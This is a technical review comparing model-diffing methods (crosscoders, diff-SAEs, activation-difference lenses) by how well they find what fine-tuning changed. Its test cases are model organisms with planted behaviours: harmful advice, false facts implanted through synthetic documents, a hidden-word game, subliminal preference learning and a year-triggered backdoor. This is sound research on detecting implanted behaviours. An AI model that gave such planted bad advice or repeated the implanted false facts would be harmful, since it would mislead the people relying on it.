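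Delta-Crosscoder sets aside 20 percent of its latents for shared features and leaves the other 80 percent for features that may differ. The shared latents get the larger budget of active places. The non-shared latents, $N$, must also predict the difference between the two models' activations, through an additional term called the delta loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \Big\|\big(h^{\text{after}} - h^{\text{before}}\big) - \sum_{j \in N} f_j\,\big(d_j^{\text{after}} - d_j^{\text{before}}\big)\Big\|_2^2$$

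Suppose a latent has an activation of 2, and its directions before and after fine-tuning point the same way but have lengths 1 and 3. It predicts a difference of $2 \times (3 - 1) = 4$. The sum leaves out the shared latents, so they can't describe the change in place of the other latents.

The training text also makes the change easier to see. The team had the original model answer half of 200,000 general prompts and the fine-tuned model answer the other half, then ran both models on every prompt and its answer. Where the fine-tuned model's answer reflects its training, the two models' activations should differ more than on a random web page. These texts supplied about 20 million of the 200 million training tokens. By default, the rest included the organism's fine-tuning data, but leaving it out in two settings gave similar latents.

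### Ten organisms, with steering as the test

The ten organisms started from Llama, Qwen and Gemma chat models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Six gave bad medical, financial or sports advice. Two had learned false facts from synthetic documents, for example that cakes should bake at 450°F. One played a game in which it hid the word "gold" and gave hints. The last had acquired a preference for cats by training on number sequences, an effect called subliminal learning. (The paper lists the false-fact model as an 8B Llama, but its dictionary size fits the 1B version.)

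For each organism, the researchers took the three non-shared latents whose directions were longest in the fine-tuned model relative to the original. They steered both models with these latents on open prompts such as "Tell me a story" and read the texts on which each latent fired most. They counted an organism as solved if any of the three passed both checks. For comparison, they trained two BatchTopK crosscoders, with budgets of 200 and 400 active latents, and a crosscoder with designated shared features, following the design of Mishra-Sharma and colleagues.

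| Organisms | Delta-Crosscoder | Designated shared features | BatchTopK, 200 active | BatchTopK, 400 active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad advice, Qwen (3) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Bad advice, Llama (3) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| False facts, Llama (2) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hidden word, Gemma (1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Love of cats, Qwen (1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

These counts are based on the organisms that the paper names. For the smaller BatchTopK crosscoder, the paper names five but gives the total as four. All four organisms that only Delta-Crosscoder solved are Llama models, so its ten-to-six advantage comes from a single model family.

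The baselines did not include a diff-SAE, so the experiment shows that these changes improve a crosscoder, but not whether the changed crosscoder outperforms a dictionary trained on the difference alone. The reported ablations vary the dictionary size and remove the fine-tuning data. They do not remove the delta loss, the new division of latents or the generated answers one at a time, so it is also unclear which of these helped.

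The tests of reliability are weaker than the coverage result. The paper calls an unsolved organism a false positive, but it is a miss. The number of selected latents that matter is more relevant, and in most settings only the top one of the three affected the behaviour. The team also trained the method on two identical copies of a model and found no latents that stood out. This is a weak check because the activation difference between identical copies is zero on every text. A more demanding control would compare two models that differ by harmless fine-tuning.

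### What the steering results say about new features

Several of the latents also changed the original model's behavior. One made it endorse the claim that professional bakers recommend preheating to 450°F, which it had correctly denied before. Of the latents from the bad-advice organisms, one made the original model give harmful advice and another made it refuse even harmless requests. Kassem and colleagues interpret the harmful-advice latent as a capability the original model had but normally did not use.

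That is a plausible account of harmful advice, and it agrees with the OpenAI experiments on the toxic persona latent. Steering is weaker evidence for the cake claim, because it shows that the original model's later layers respond to the direction in the right way, but not that the model ever used the direction without steering.

The decoder lengths also suggest that existing features changed. The paper measures each direction's length as a share of the two lengths combined, so 0.5 means they are equal. In the run without fine-tuning data, the most extreme latent had a value of 52.5, presumably a percentage, which the paper calls comparable to the full runs. At 52.5 percent, the longer direction is only about a tenth longer than the other, and the crosscoder's usual rule would give a $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$ of about 0.55, well inside the range for shared latents. A latent can therefore control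 a planted behaviour even when its decoder lengths are far from the cut-off for a model-specific latent.

### One loss with an adjustable weight

The crosscoder and the diff-SAE look like rival designs, but the proposed extra term for the crosscoder's loss makes them two ends of one family. With a weight $w$ on the dot product of the two models' errors, the reconstruction loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_w = \|\varepsilon^{\text{chat}}\|^2 + \|\varepsilon^{\text{base}}\|^2 - 2w\,\varepsilon^{\text{chat}} \cdot \varepsilon^{\text{base}}$$

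At $w = 0$ this is the crosscoder's loss, and at $w = 1$ it is the error in the difference alone. The same expression can be written as

$$\mathcal{L}_w = \frac{1+w}{2}\,\|\varepsilon^{\text{chat}} - \varepsilon^{\text{base}}\|^2 + \frac{1-w}{2}\,\|\varepsilon^{\text{chat}} + \varepsilon^{\text{base}}\|^2$$

The crosscoder's loss counts errors in the difference and errors in the sum equally, though the sum mostly reflects what the models have in common. With the weight $w$ at 0.5, errors in the difference count three times as much as errors in the sum, and at $w = 1$ errors in the sum no longer count.

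A crosscoder at $w = 1$ still encodes both models' activations, so it could in principle distinguish a new feature from an amplified one, which a diff-SAE cannot. But the loss does not encourage this, since one latent is enough for both features if they add the same amount to the difference. An intermediate weight would encourage it somewhat, because the dictionary would again have to reconstruct what the base model already had.

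Decoder lengths are also uninformative at $w = 1$, because only the difference $d_j^{\text{chat}} - d_j^{\text{base}}$ affects the loss, and adding the same vector to both directions leaves it unchanged. A latent with lengths 3 and 0 is then equivalent to one with lengths 8 and 5, but the norm rule would label them differently. Anyone training with $w$ near 1 would therefore need latent scaling or another test on the activations.

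Delta-Crosscoder adds the difference error to the usual loss with a weight of 0.005. If this term covered all latents and had the same scale as the reconstruction loss, the weight would correspond to $w = 0.005/1.005$, or about 0.005, which is almost an ordinary crosscoder. The scales may differ, since the paper reports that larger weights came to dominate training. Still, the small weight is a reason to suspect that much of the improvement comes from the division of latents and the generated answers. Training the same dictionary at several values of $w$ would test this directly.

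### Reading the average difference without a dictionary

The change in a narrow organism can be conspicuous enough to find without a dictionary. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) ran 10,000 random web texts through each organism and its original model. They compared the two models' middle-layer activations at only the first five tokens of each text, and averaged the difference at each position over the texts. Their Activation Difference Lens (ADL) interprets the five resulting vectors.

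Two techniques convert each vector into words. The logit lens applies the model's final step to the vector as if it were a finished activation. Patchscope inserts the vector into a prompt that repeats words and records which word the model produces next. For a model trained on false facts about cakes, the words included "Culinary". Steering the fine-tuned model with the average difference also made its answers to unrelated prompts resemble the fine-tuning data.

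The tests covered 33 model organisms based on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. An agent built on GPT-5 received the words and the steered answers, could send up to five prompts to the models, and then described what the fine-tuning had taught. A grader scored each description from 1 to 5, where 2 meant that it got the general subject right.

| Information given to the agent | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
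|---|---|---|
| ADL results and five prompts | 91% | 30% |
| ADL results only | 82% | 24% |
| No ADL results, 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

ADL is a demanding baseline for any dictionary because it requires no training, while Delta-Crosscoder requires 200 million training tokens. *Delta-Crosscoder* reports grades similar to ADL's on bad advice and false facts, the same perfect grade on the hidden word, and a lower one on the love of cats. It presents the method's independence from an interactive agent as an advantage, but the second row of the table shows that ADL also works well without interaction. On these organisms, the dictionary gives researchers separate latents to inspect and steer with, but it has not yet been better than ADL at identifying what was planted.

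Users of a diff-SAE who examine only the latents could also miss the constant shift that ADL reads, because the dictionary's bias may absorb it. The effect of Kumar's backdoor depends on the year, so it is not a constant shift.

### How far narrow organisms resemble chat training

The ADL team suspected that the constant shift is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, the model can lower its loss by representing "cakes" all the time. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned activation that lies along the average difference $\bar\delta$ with the original model's value:

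$$\tilde h = P\,h^{\text{before}} + (I - P)\,h^{\text{after}}, \qquad P = \frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^{\top}}{\|\bar\delta\|^2}$$

The matrix $P$ keeps only the part of a vector along $\bar\delta$. Replacing the activations along this direction made all three models' predictions worse on the fine-tuning documents. On general web text, predictions improved for Qwen and Llama, as expected under the overfitting explanation. For Gemma, they became slightly worse, about as much as when the team replaced the activations along unrelated directions.

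Adding web text to the 40,000 synthetic documents weakened the trace, and as few as 4,000 web texts reduced it substantially. With equal amounts of both, no agent averaged a grade above 2. The models also learned the false facts less well, particularly the small Llama model, so making a model organism more realistic can weaken the behaviour it is supposed to have.

Chat training resembles the mixed data more than the pure kind, because it covers many subjects and behaviours. When the team applied ADL to ordinary chat training, it found little or no readable trace. This doesn't show that chat training changes little, because a large change on a few tokens barely affects the average difference. If chat training adds a refusal feature at strength 5 on one token in 1,000, the feature contributes only 0.005 to the average, a hundredth of what a constant shift of length 0.5 contributes. A dictionary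 should be most useful in this situation, because it can in principle give the refusal feature its own latent, but organisms with a constant shift hardly test that ability.

Another experiment shows that the effects of narrow training stand out strongly even among those of chat training. For five false facts in two models, the team compared the fine-tuned chat model with the pretrained base model, so the difference also included all of chat training. The agent's grades did not change significantly. A method can therefore find a planted fact on top of chat training and still be poor at describing chat training.

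Neither Kumar nor Kassem and colleagues tested their dictionaries on a pair of base and chat models. A test closer to that case would plant a few behaviours in the data for a full chat-training run, then compare the resulting model with the base model. Researchers would know in advance only a small part of what changed, but a method would have to find that part among thousands of ordinary changes.

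## Why the methods disagree about the same feature

Two kinds of crosscoder trained on Gemma 2 2B lead to different conclusions about whether refusal is new. In the BatchTopK crosscoder of Minder and colleagues, several refusal latents count as chat-only. In a variant called the tied crosscoder, a refusal latent fires for both models together about five times as often as for the chat model alone, so most of its activity counts as shared.

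Two dictionaries can give different results for the same feature without either being wrong, because each method has its own rule for what counts as new. A feature that chat training changed but did not create can count as new under one rule but not another.

### One feature in seven comparisons

An invented case separates differences of definition from errors in training. Take one feature with a direction of length 1 and a strength of 2 wherever the base model has it. All other features are at right angles to it, and every dictionary has learned perfect latents, which fire at exactly the right strength on exactly the right tokens. The case uses four changes:

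- Amplified: the strength rises to 3 on the same texts.
- Repurposed: the feature keeps its old texts and also appears, at strength 2, on an equal number of new ones.
- Rotated: the direction turns by 60 degrees, and the strength and texts stay the same.
- New: the feature has a strength of 2 in the chat model, and the base model has nothing in that direction.

The results below are calculated from the methods' formulas, not measured. The crosscoder is the reference, and $r$ is the correlation between the firing of the chat latent and that of its base counterpart.

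| Change | BatchTopK crosscoder | Frozen base dictionary | Fine-tuned dictionary | Matched by direction | Matched by firing | chat-SAE | diff-SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Shared (Δ = 0.5) | Same firing | Cosine 1 | Match | Match (r = 1) | ν = 1 | No latent |
| Amplified | In between (Δ = 0.67) | Fires 50% more strongly | Cosine 1 | Match | Match (r = 1) | ν = 0.67 | ν = 0.67 |
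| Repurposed | One shared latent, one chat-only | Fires on twice as many tokens | Cosine 1 | Match | Borderline (r = 0.71) | ν = 0.5 | ν = 0 |
| Rotated | Shared (Δ = 0.5) | Fires half as strongly | Cosine 0.5 | No match | Match (r = 1) | ν = 0.5 | ν = −1 |
| New | Chat-only (Δ = 1) | No latent | An old latent turns | No match | No match | ν = 0 | ν = 0 |

With a cosine cut-off of 0.7 and a ν cut-off of 0.3, the diff-SAE classifies the repurposed feature as new, while any method that compares directions classifies it as unchanged. The crosscoder classifies the rotated feature as shared, but pairing separate dictionaries by direction finds no match for it. These dictionaries are all perfect, so better training would not remove the disagreement.

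### Amplified features and the choice of cut-off

For the amplified feature, the chat-SAE's latent fires at 3 and the base activation extends only 2 along its direction, so ν is 2/3. The diff-SAE's latent fires at 1, the size of the increase. Its contribution needs a multiplier of 2 to match the base activation and 3 to match the chat activation, so ν is again 2/3. If chat training amplifies a feature by a factor $a$, then

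$$\nu = \frac{1}{a}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{norm}} = 1 - \frac{1}{2a}$$

A cut-off of 0.3 for ν therefore selects features that became more than 3.3 times as strong. The crosscoder's cut-off of 0.9 requires one model's direction to be more than 5 times as long as the other's. The tied-crosscoder experiments used a looser rule for standard crosscoders, counting a latent as exclusive to one model if that model's direction made up more than 70% of the two directions' combined length, which requires a factor of only 2.3.

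Suppose chat training makes a feature four times as strong. Latent scaling classifies it as chat-specific (ν = 0.25), and so does the looser norm rule (0.8). The stricter norm rule gives 0.875 and leaves it unclassified. Fine-tuned and matched dictionaries show no change, and would show none even if the feature became 1,000 times as strong, because its direction has not changed.

Chat training can also shift the reference value for a shared feature, because it can amplify shared representations in general, as Minder and colleagues found in Gemma. If chat training made every feature 20 percent stronger, an otherwise unchanged feature would have a ν of 0.83, so the typical ratio among shared latents would be a better reference point than 1.

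### Repurposed features and the choice of text

Refusal can be both shared and chat-only because the BatchTopK crosscoder splits a repurposed feature into two latents, a shared one for the old texts and a chat-only one for the new texts. The feature then appears in both lists, and someone who reads only the chat-only list will probably think it is new. This split needs an extra latent, as Minder and colleagues note, so a crosscoder with a crowded dictionary may not learn it.

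For the chat-SAE, the ν of a repurposed feature is $p$, the share of its squared firing strength that falls on the old texts, so ν depends on the test text. It is 1 on web pages where the feature appears only in its old contexts, and 0 on conversations where the feature appears only in new ones. Minder and colleagues computed their ratios on 50 million tokens from a mixture of web text and chats. A larger share of chats would have lowered the ratio of every feature that chat training extended to conversations, even with both models unchanged.

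Matching latents by when they fire depends on the text in a similar way. For a rare feature that has the same strength wherever it appears, the correlation between the base and chat latents is about $\sqrt{p}$. With equal numbers of old and new tokens, the correlation is 0.71, just above a cut-off of 0.7. With three new tokens for each old one, it falls to 0.5 and the match fails.

### Rotated features and negative ratios

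The diff-SAE's result for the rotated feature is the strangest in the table. The difference between the old and new contributions is as long as each of them, and it lies 60 degrees from the new direction and 120 degrees from the old one. The latent's multipliers are therefore 0.5 for the chat activation and −0.5 for the base activation, which gives a ν of −1.

The size of the turn does not affect ν, because the difference between two vectors of equal length always leans toward one and equally far away from the other. A turn of only 5 degrees leaves a difference of length 0.17, but ν is still −1. Anyone who selects all latents with ν below 0.3 will therefore count the turned feature as chat-specific, along with the new features.

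Minder and colleagues removed latents with a negative $\beta^{\text{base}}$ from their crosscoder analysis. In the L1 crosscoder, 46 latents were negative for the reconstruction ratio and one for the error ratio. The BatchTopK crosscoder had none. They suspected these latents were artefacts because they typically fired weakly and barely improved the reconstruction. Removing them is reasonable for a crosscoder, where latent scaling uses the chat direction and a feature has to rotate by more than 90 degrees to produce a negative value. In a diff-SAE, any feature that rotates without being amplified normally has a negative value, so the same filter would discard all such features.

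The comparison on Gemma counted the latents with ratios at or below each cut-off but did not count negative ratios separately, so some of the diff-SAE's many chat-specific latents could describe small rotations. A histogram that included negative ratios would show how many.

A feature that chat training removes causes a related problem. The diff-SAE's latent points opposite to the feature's old direction, and its multiplier for the chat activation is zero, so ν is undefined. In a real model, slight overlap with other features would make that multiplier a small positive or negative number, so ν could be very large and of either sign. Reporting both multipliers alongside ν would avoid this confusion.

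A crosscoder records rotation, but the norm rule misses it because it compares only the lengths of the directions. The rotated feature gets one latent with two directions of equal length and a cosine similarity of 0.5. When Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared a base model with a version trained only to be helpful, most shared latents had a cosine near 1, with a broad tail that reached negative values. Latents in the tail often fired on single tokens in specific contexts.

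Rotation may also explain why the norm rule and latent scaling do not fully agree. For amplified features, $\Delta_{\text{norm}} = 1 - \nu/2$, so either measure determines the other. But a rotation lowers ν without changing either length. In the real BatchTopK crosscoder, Minder and colleagues found correlations of 0.73 and 0.87 between the norm rule and the two variants of the ratio. The cosine between the two directions of each latent would show how much of the remaining disagreement comes from rotation.

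For a fine-tuned dictionary, the result depends on the number of steps. If researchers move the dictionary to the chat model in one step, a latent that turns 60 degrees (cosine 0.5) falls below the 0.7 cut-off, but one that turns 40 degrees (cosine 0.77) does not. The two-path method of Bricken and colleagues requires the latent to turn in the second step of both paths, so it would usually miss even the 60-degree turn if the feature occurs in ordinary text.

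### What an apparently new feature can be

A new feature produces a clear result in every comparison except the one that uses the frozen base dictionary, but repurposed or rotated features also produce most of these results.

Minder and colleagues could not separate novel latents from shifted ones. They attribute this to the crosscoder's architecture, which has no mechanism for making the distinction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research for AI safety, says that dictionary methods in general cannot currently distinguish features that fine-tuning introduced from ones the model merely represents differently. It recommends treating model-exclusive features as hypotheses.

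Features can also change in more than one way, which makes them harder to classify. If a feature becomes $a$ times as strong and its direction turns so that the cosine between old and new is $c$, the ratios are

$$\nu_{\text{chat-SAE}} = \frac{c}{a}, \qquad \nu_{\text{diff-SAE}} = \frac{ac - 1}{a^2 - ac}$$

With $a = 2$ and a turn of 60 degrees, the chat-SAE gives 0.25. The diff-SAE gives exactly 0, the same as for a new feature, because the difference between the two contributions is at right angles to the old direction. The old direction is also too far away for a match. Only the firing pattern shows that the base model had this feature on all the same texts.

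### Changing a correlation instead of adding a feature

In real models, a crosscoder can produce latents that appear exclusive to one model even when training has added no new concept. In 2025, the researcher who designed the tied crosscoder fine-tuned two copies of Gemma 2 2B on 1,000 texts leading up to the word "blue" and 1,000 leading up to "green". The first copy was trained to predict the colour that actually came next. The second was trained to predict the wrong colour for half of the texts, which was meant to make the two colour features more correlated. Neither colour was new to the original model.

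A standard crosscoder trained on these two copies produced one latent exclusive to each copy. Both latents had "blue" and "green" among the three tokens they promoted most, and their directions had a cosine similarity of 0.97. One concept had therefore become two latents, each of which would count as a difference between the models. In a comparison of the second copy with the original Gemma, the crosscoder had a blue and green latent exclusive to the fine-tuned copy. The original model had no such exclusive latent, but a shared latent had a cosine similarity of 0.91 to the fine-tuned copy's exclusive one.

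The experiment shows that exclusive latents can appear without a new concept, but not that the change in correlation caused them. Latent decoupling can split a shared feature into an exclusive pair even if the models are identical. A crosscoder trained on two copies that had both learned the correct colours would show how often that happens, but the researcher did not report one. The cut-offs of 0.3 and 0.7 also count features as exclusive when they differ only moderately in strength.

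Mishra-Sharma and colleagues obtained similar latents in a more controlled setting. They generated artificial activations for two models from one common pool of features and varied how often each feature appeared in both models at once. Features that mostly appeared independently in the two models became exclusive latents, in similar numbers for each model, even though every feature in the pool belonged to both models. Their motivating example was a refusal feature that responds to the assistant's refusal in the base model, and also to the user's request after fine-tuning.

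This toy model may also explain why real crosscoders found similar numbers of exclusive latents in both models. An earlier version, in which each feature was strictly shared or exclusive, did not reproduce that symmetry. The explanation is uncertain, because another team's crosscoders for open models were not symmetrical. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, concludes more broadly from the first team's experiments that a property researchers attribute to a difference between models can come partly from training the dictionary.

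Some evidence suggests that chat training changes correlations like these. The designer of the tied crosscoder used public SAEs for the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 9B to find latents that fire more before refusals than before agreement, and latents that fire more on harmful requests than on harmless ones. The two groups overlapped more in the chat model. However, each model had its own SAE, so differences between the dictionaries could explain the change in overlap.

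### A dictionary that allows separate firing

The tied crosscoder was an attempt to represent repurposing directly. Its latents come in groups of three, with one firing strength for both models, one for the base model alone and one for the chat model alone. Each group has one direction per model:

$$\hat h^{\text{base}} = \sum_i \big(f_i^{\text{shared}} + f_i^{\text{base}}\big)\, d_i^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat h^{\text{chat}} = \sum_i \big(f_i^{\text{shared}} + f_i^{\text{chat}}\big)\, d_i^{\text{chat}}$$

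A feature can therefore keep one identity even if it fires at different times in the two models. A modified penalty favors using the shared strength wherever both models have the feature. The researcher trained 16,384 groups on 250 million tokens of web text and chats. To measure how new a feature was, the researcher divided the number of times it fired in the chat model alone by the number of times it fired in both models. In the toy case, this ratio would be 0 for the amplified and rotated features and 1 for the repurposed one. It would have no upper limit for a new feature, because the shared strength would never fire.

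For the refusal group, the ratio was about 0.2. Its chat part fired when the assistant declined a request in a conversation, and its base part fired on refusals in question-and-answer web pages. The base part of another refusal group fired on legal and medical disclaimers. The researcher concluded that the chat model had combined several kinds of refusal already present in the base model. This result is more informative than a chat-only label because it points to the texts the behaviour may have come from.

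In these experiments, in every group whose chat part ever fired, the shared part fired more often. Taken at face value, this means chat training created no entirely new features at this layer. But the penalty favors merging concepts into one group, and the researcher suspected that a weaker penalty might uncover new features. The tied crosscoder probably also has the standard crosscoder's bias toward shared features.

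### Which pairs of methods separate the changes

Combining two methods can separate changes that neither separates alone. One can either match two dictionaries twice, once by the directions of their features and once by when they fire, or apply latent scaling to both a chat-SAE and a diff-SAE.

| Change | Match by direction | Match by firing | ν in chat-SAE | ν in diff-SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
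| Unchanged | Yes | Yes | 1 | No latent |
| Amplified | Yes | Yes | Below 1 | Same as in chat-SAE |
| Repurposed | Yes | Partial | Between 0 and 1 | 0 |
| Rotated | No | Yes | Cosine of the turn | −1 |
| New | No | No | 0 | 0 |

The two matches distinguish repurposed, rotated and new features from one another, but not unchanged features from amplified ones. Comparing average firing strengths distinguishes those two. The matches' weakness is that they rely on separately trained dictionaries, which are unstable.

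The two SAEs can in principle distinguish all five cases without a base dictionary. Researchers still have to match the diff-SAE's latents to the chat-SAE's, but they can compare the firing token by token because both SAEs fire on the same texts run through the same pair of models. This comparison also helps distinguish the feature that doubled in strength and turned by 60 degrees from a repurposed feature, whose ratios look like its own 0.25 and 0. The diff-SAE's latent fires on all the tokens that activate the chat-SAE's latent, whereas for a repurposed feature it fires on only some of them.

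Real ratios are rarely exactly 0, since even a new direction overlaps with some old features. If only 2 percent of a repurposed feature's squared firing falls on its old texts, its chat-SAE ratio is 0.02, which a new feature with a little overlap could also have. To check whether the base model uses the direction on other texts, researchers can read the pretraining tokens whose activations extend furthest along it. If these tokens have the same meaning as the texts on which the latent fires in the chat model, the feature is old. Every direction has some highest-scoring tokens, so researchers should compare them with the highest-scoring tokens for random directions.

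A feature that changed both its direction and the texts it activates on would match the old feature on neither, so it would look new in every column. The only thing left to compare would be its effect on the model's output.

### Comparing effects instead of latents

Steering the base model with a chat latent's direction, as *Delta-Crosscoder* does with its planted behaviours, tests for such an effect. If the model responds, that is evidence that the feature is not new, but it does not show which of the other changes occurred. For the rotated feature, half of any push along the new direction is along the old one, so a strong enough push may produce the old effect and make the feature look merely amplified. The test is also useful when a dictionary shows no counterpart in the original model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a latent for confessing past faults that appears only after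 fine-tuning, and notes that the original model may still have representations that could steer it toward confessing.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* uses a stricter version, designed for comparing models from different families. Jiralerspong and Bricken first fit a linear map that predicts the second model's activations from the first's, without using the dictionary. They translate a latent's direction with this map, steer the first model with the original direction and the second with the translated one, and have Claude rate the similarity of the results from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is 6 minus this rating, so a latent whose effect does not transfer scores 5.

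They applied the test to crosscoders for a Llama and a Qwen model. For the standard crosscoder, they sampled from the 500 latents on each side whose two directions differed most in length. On the Llama side, the average relative length was 0.89, so one direction was eight times as long as the other. Many of these latents still scored 1, meaning their effects transferred almost perfectly. The norm rule had therefore labelled some features as exclusive to one model even though the other could reproduce them. Scores of 5 were more common in a crosscoder with latents reserved for each model.

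The same map would be useful for a base and a chat model. In the toy case, the best linear map from chat to base activations sends the rotated feature's new direction back to its old one at full length. It shrinks an amplified direction to $1/a$ of its length and a repurposed one to $p$ of its length, and it sends a new direction to zero. So it separates rotated features from new ones, which a cosine comparison cannot do. This works less well if the new feature usually appears with an old one. A new refusal feature that appears mostly on harmful requests would map partly to the base model's harm feature, and steering with it could have a related effect. Base and chat models also answer the same prompt very differently, which would lower the similarity ratings for every latent.

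Researchers can check these classifications against the truth only on synthetic activations. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* includes such a test, with 2,048 concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model. Reserving latents for each model recovered more of the exclusive concepts but usually produced more false positives, some of which were shared concepts. The test included only shared and exclusive concepts, and Mishra-Sharma and colleagues studied rotation and separate firing in different versions of their toy model. A synthetic test with all five changes, alone and in combination, would measure how often each method confuses one with another when its latents are imperfect.
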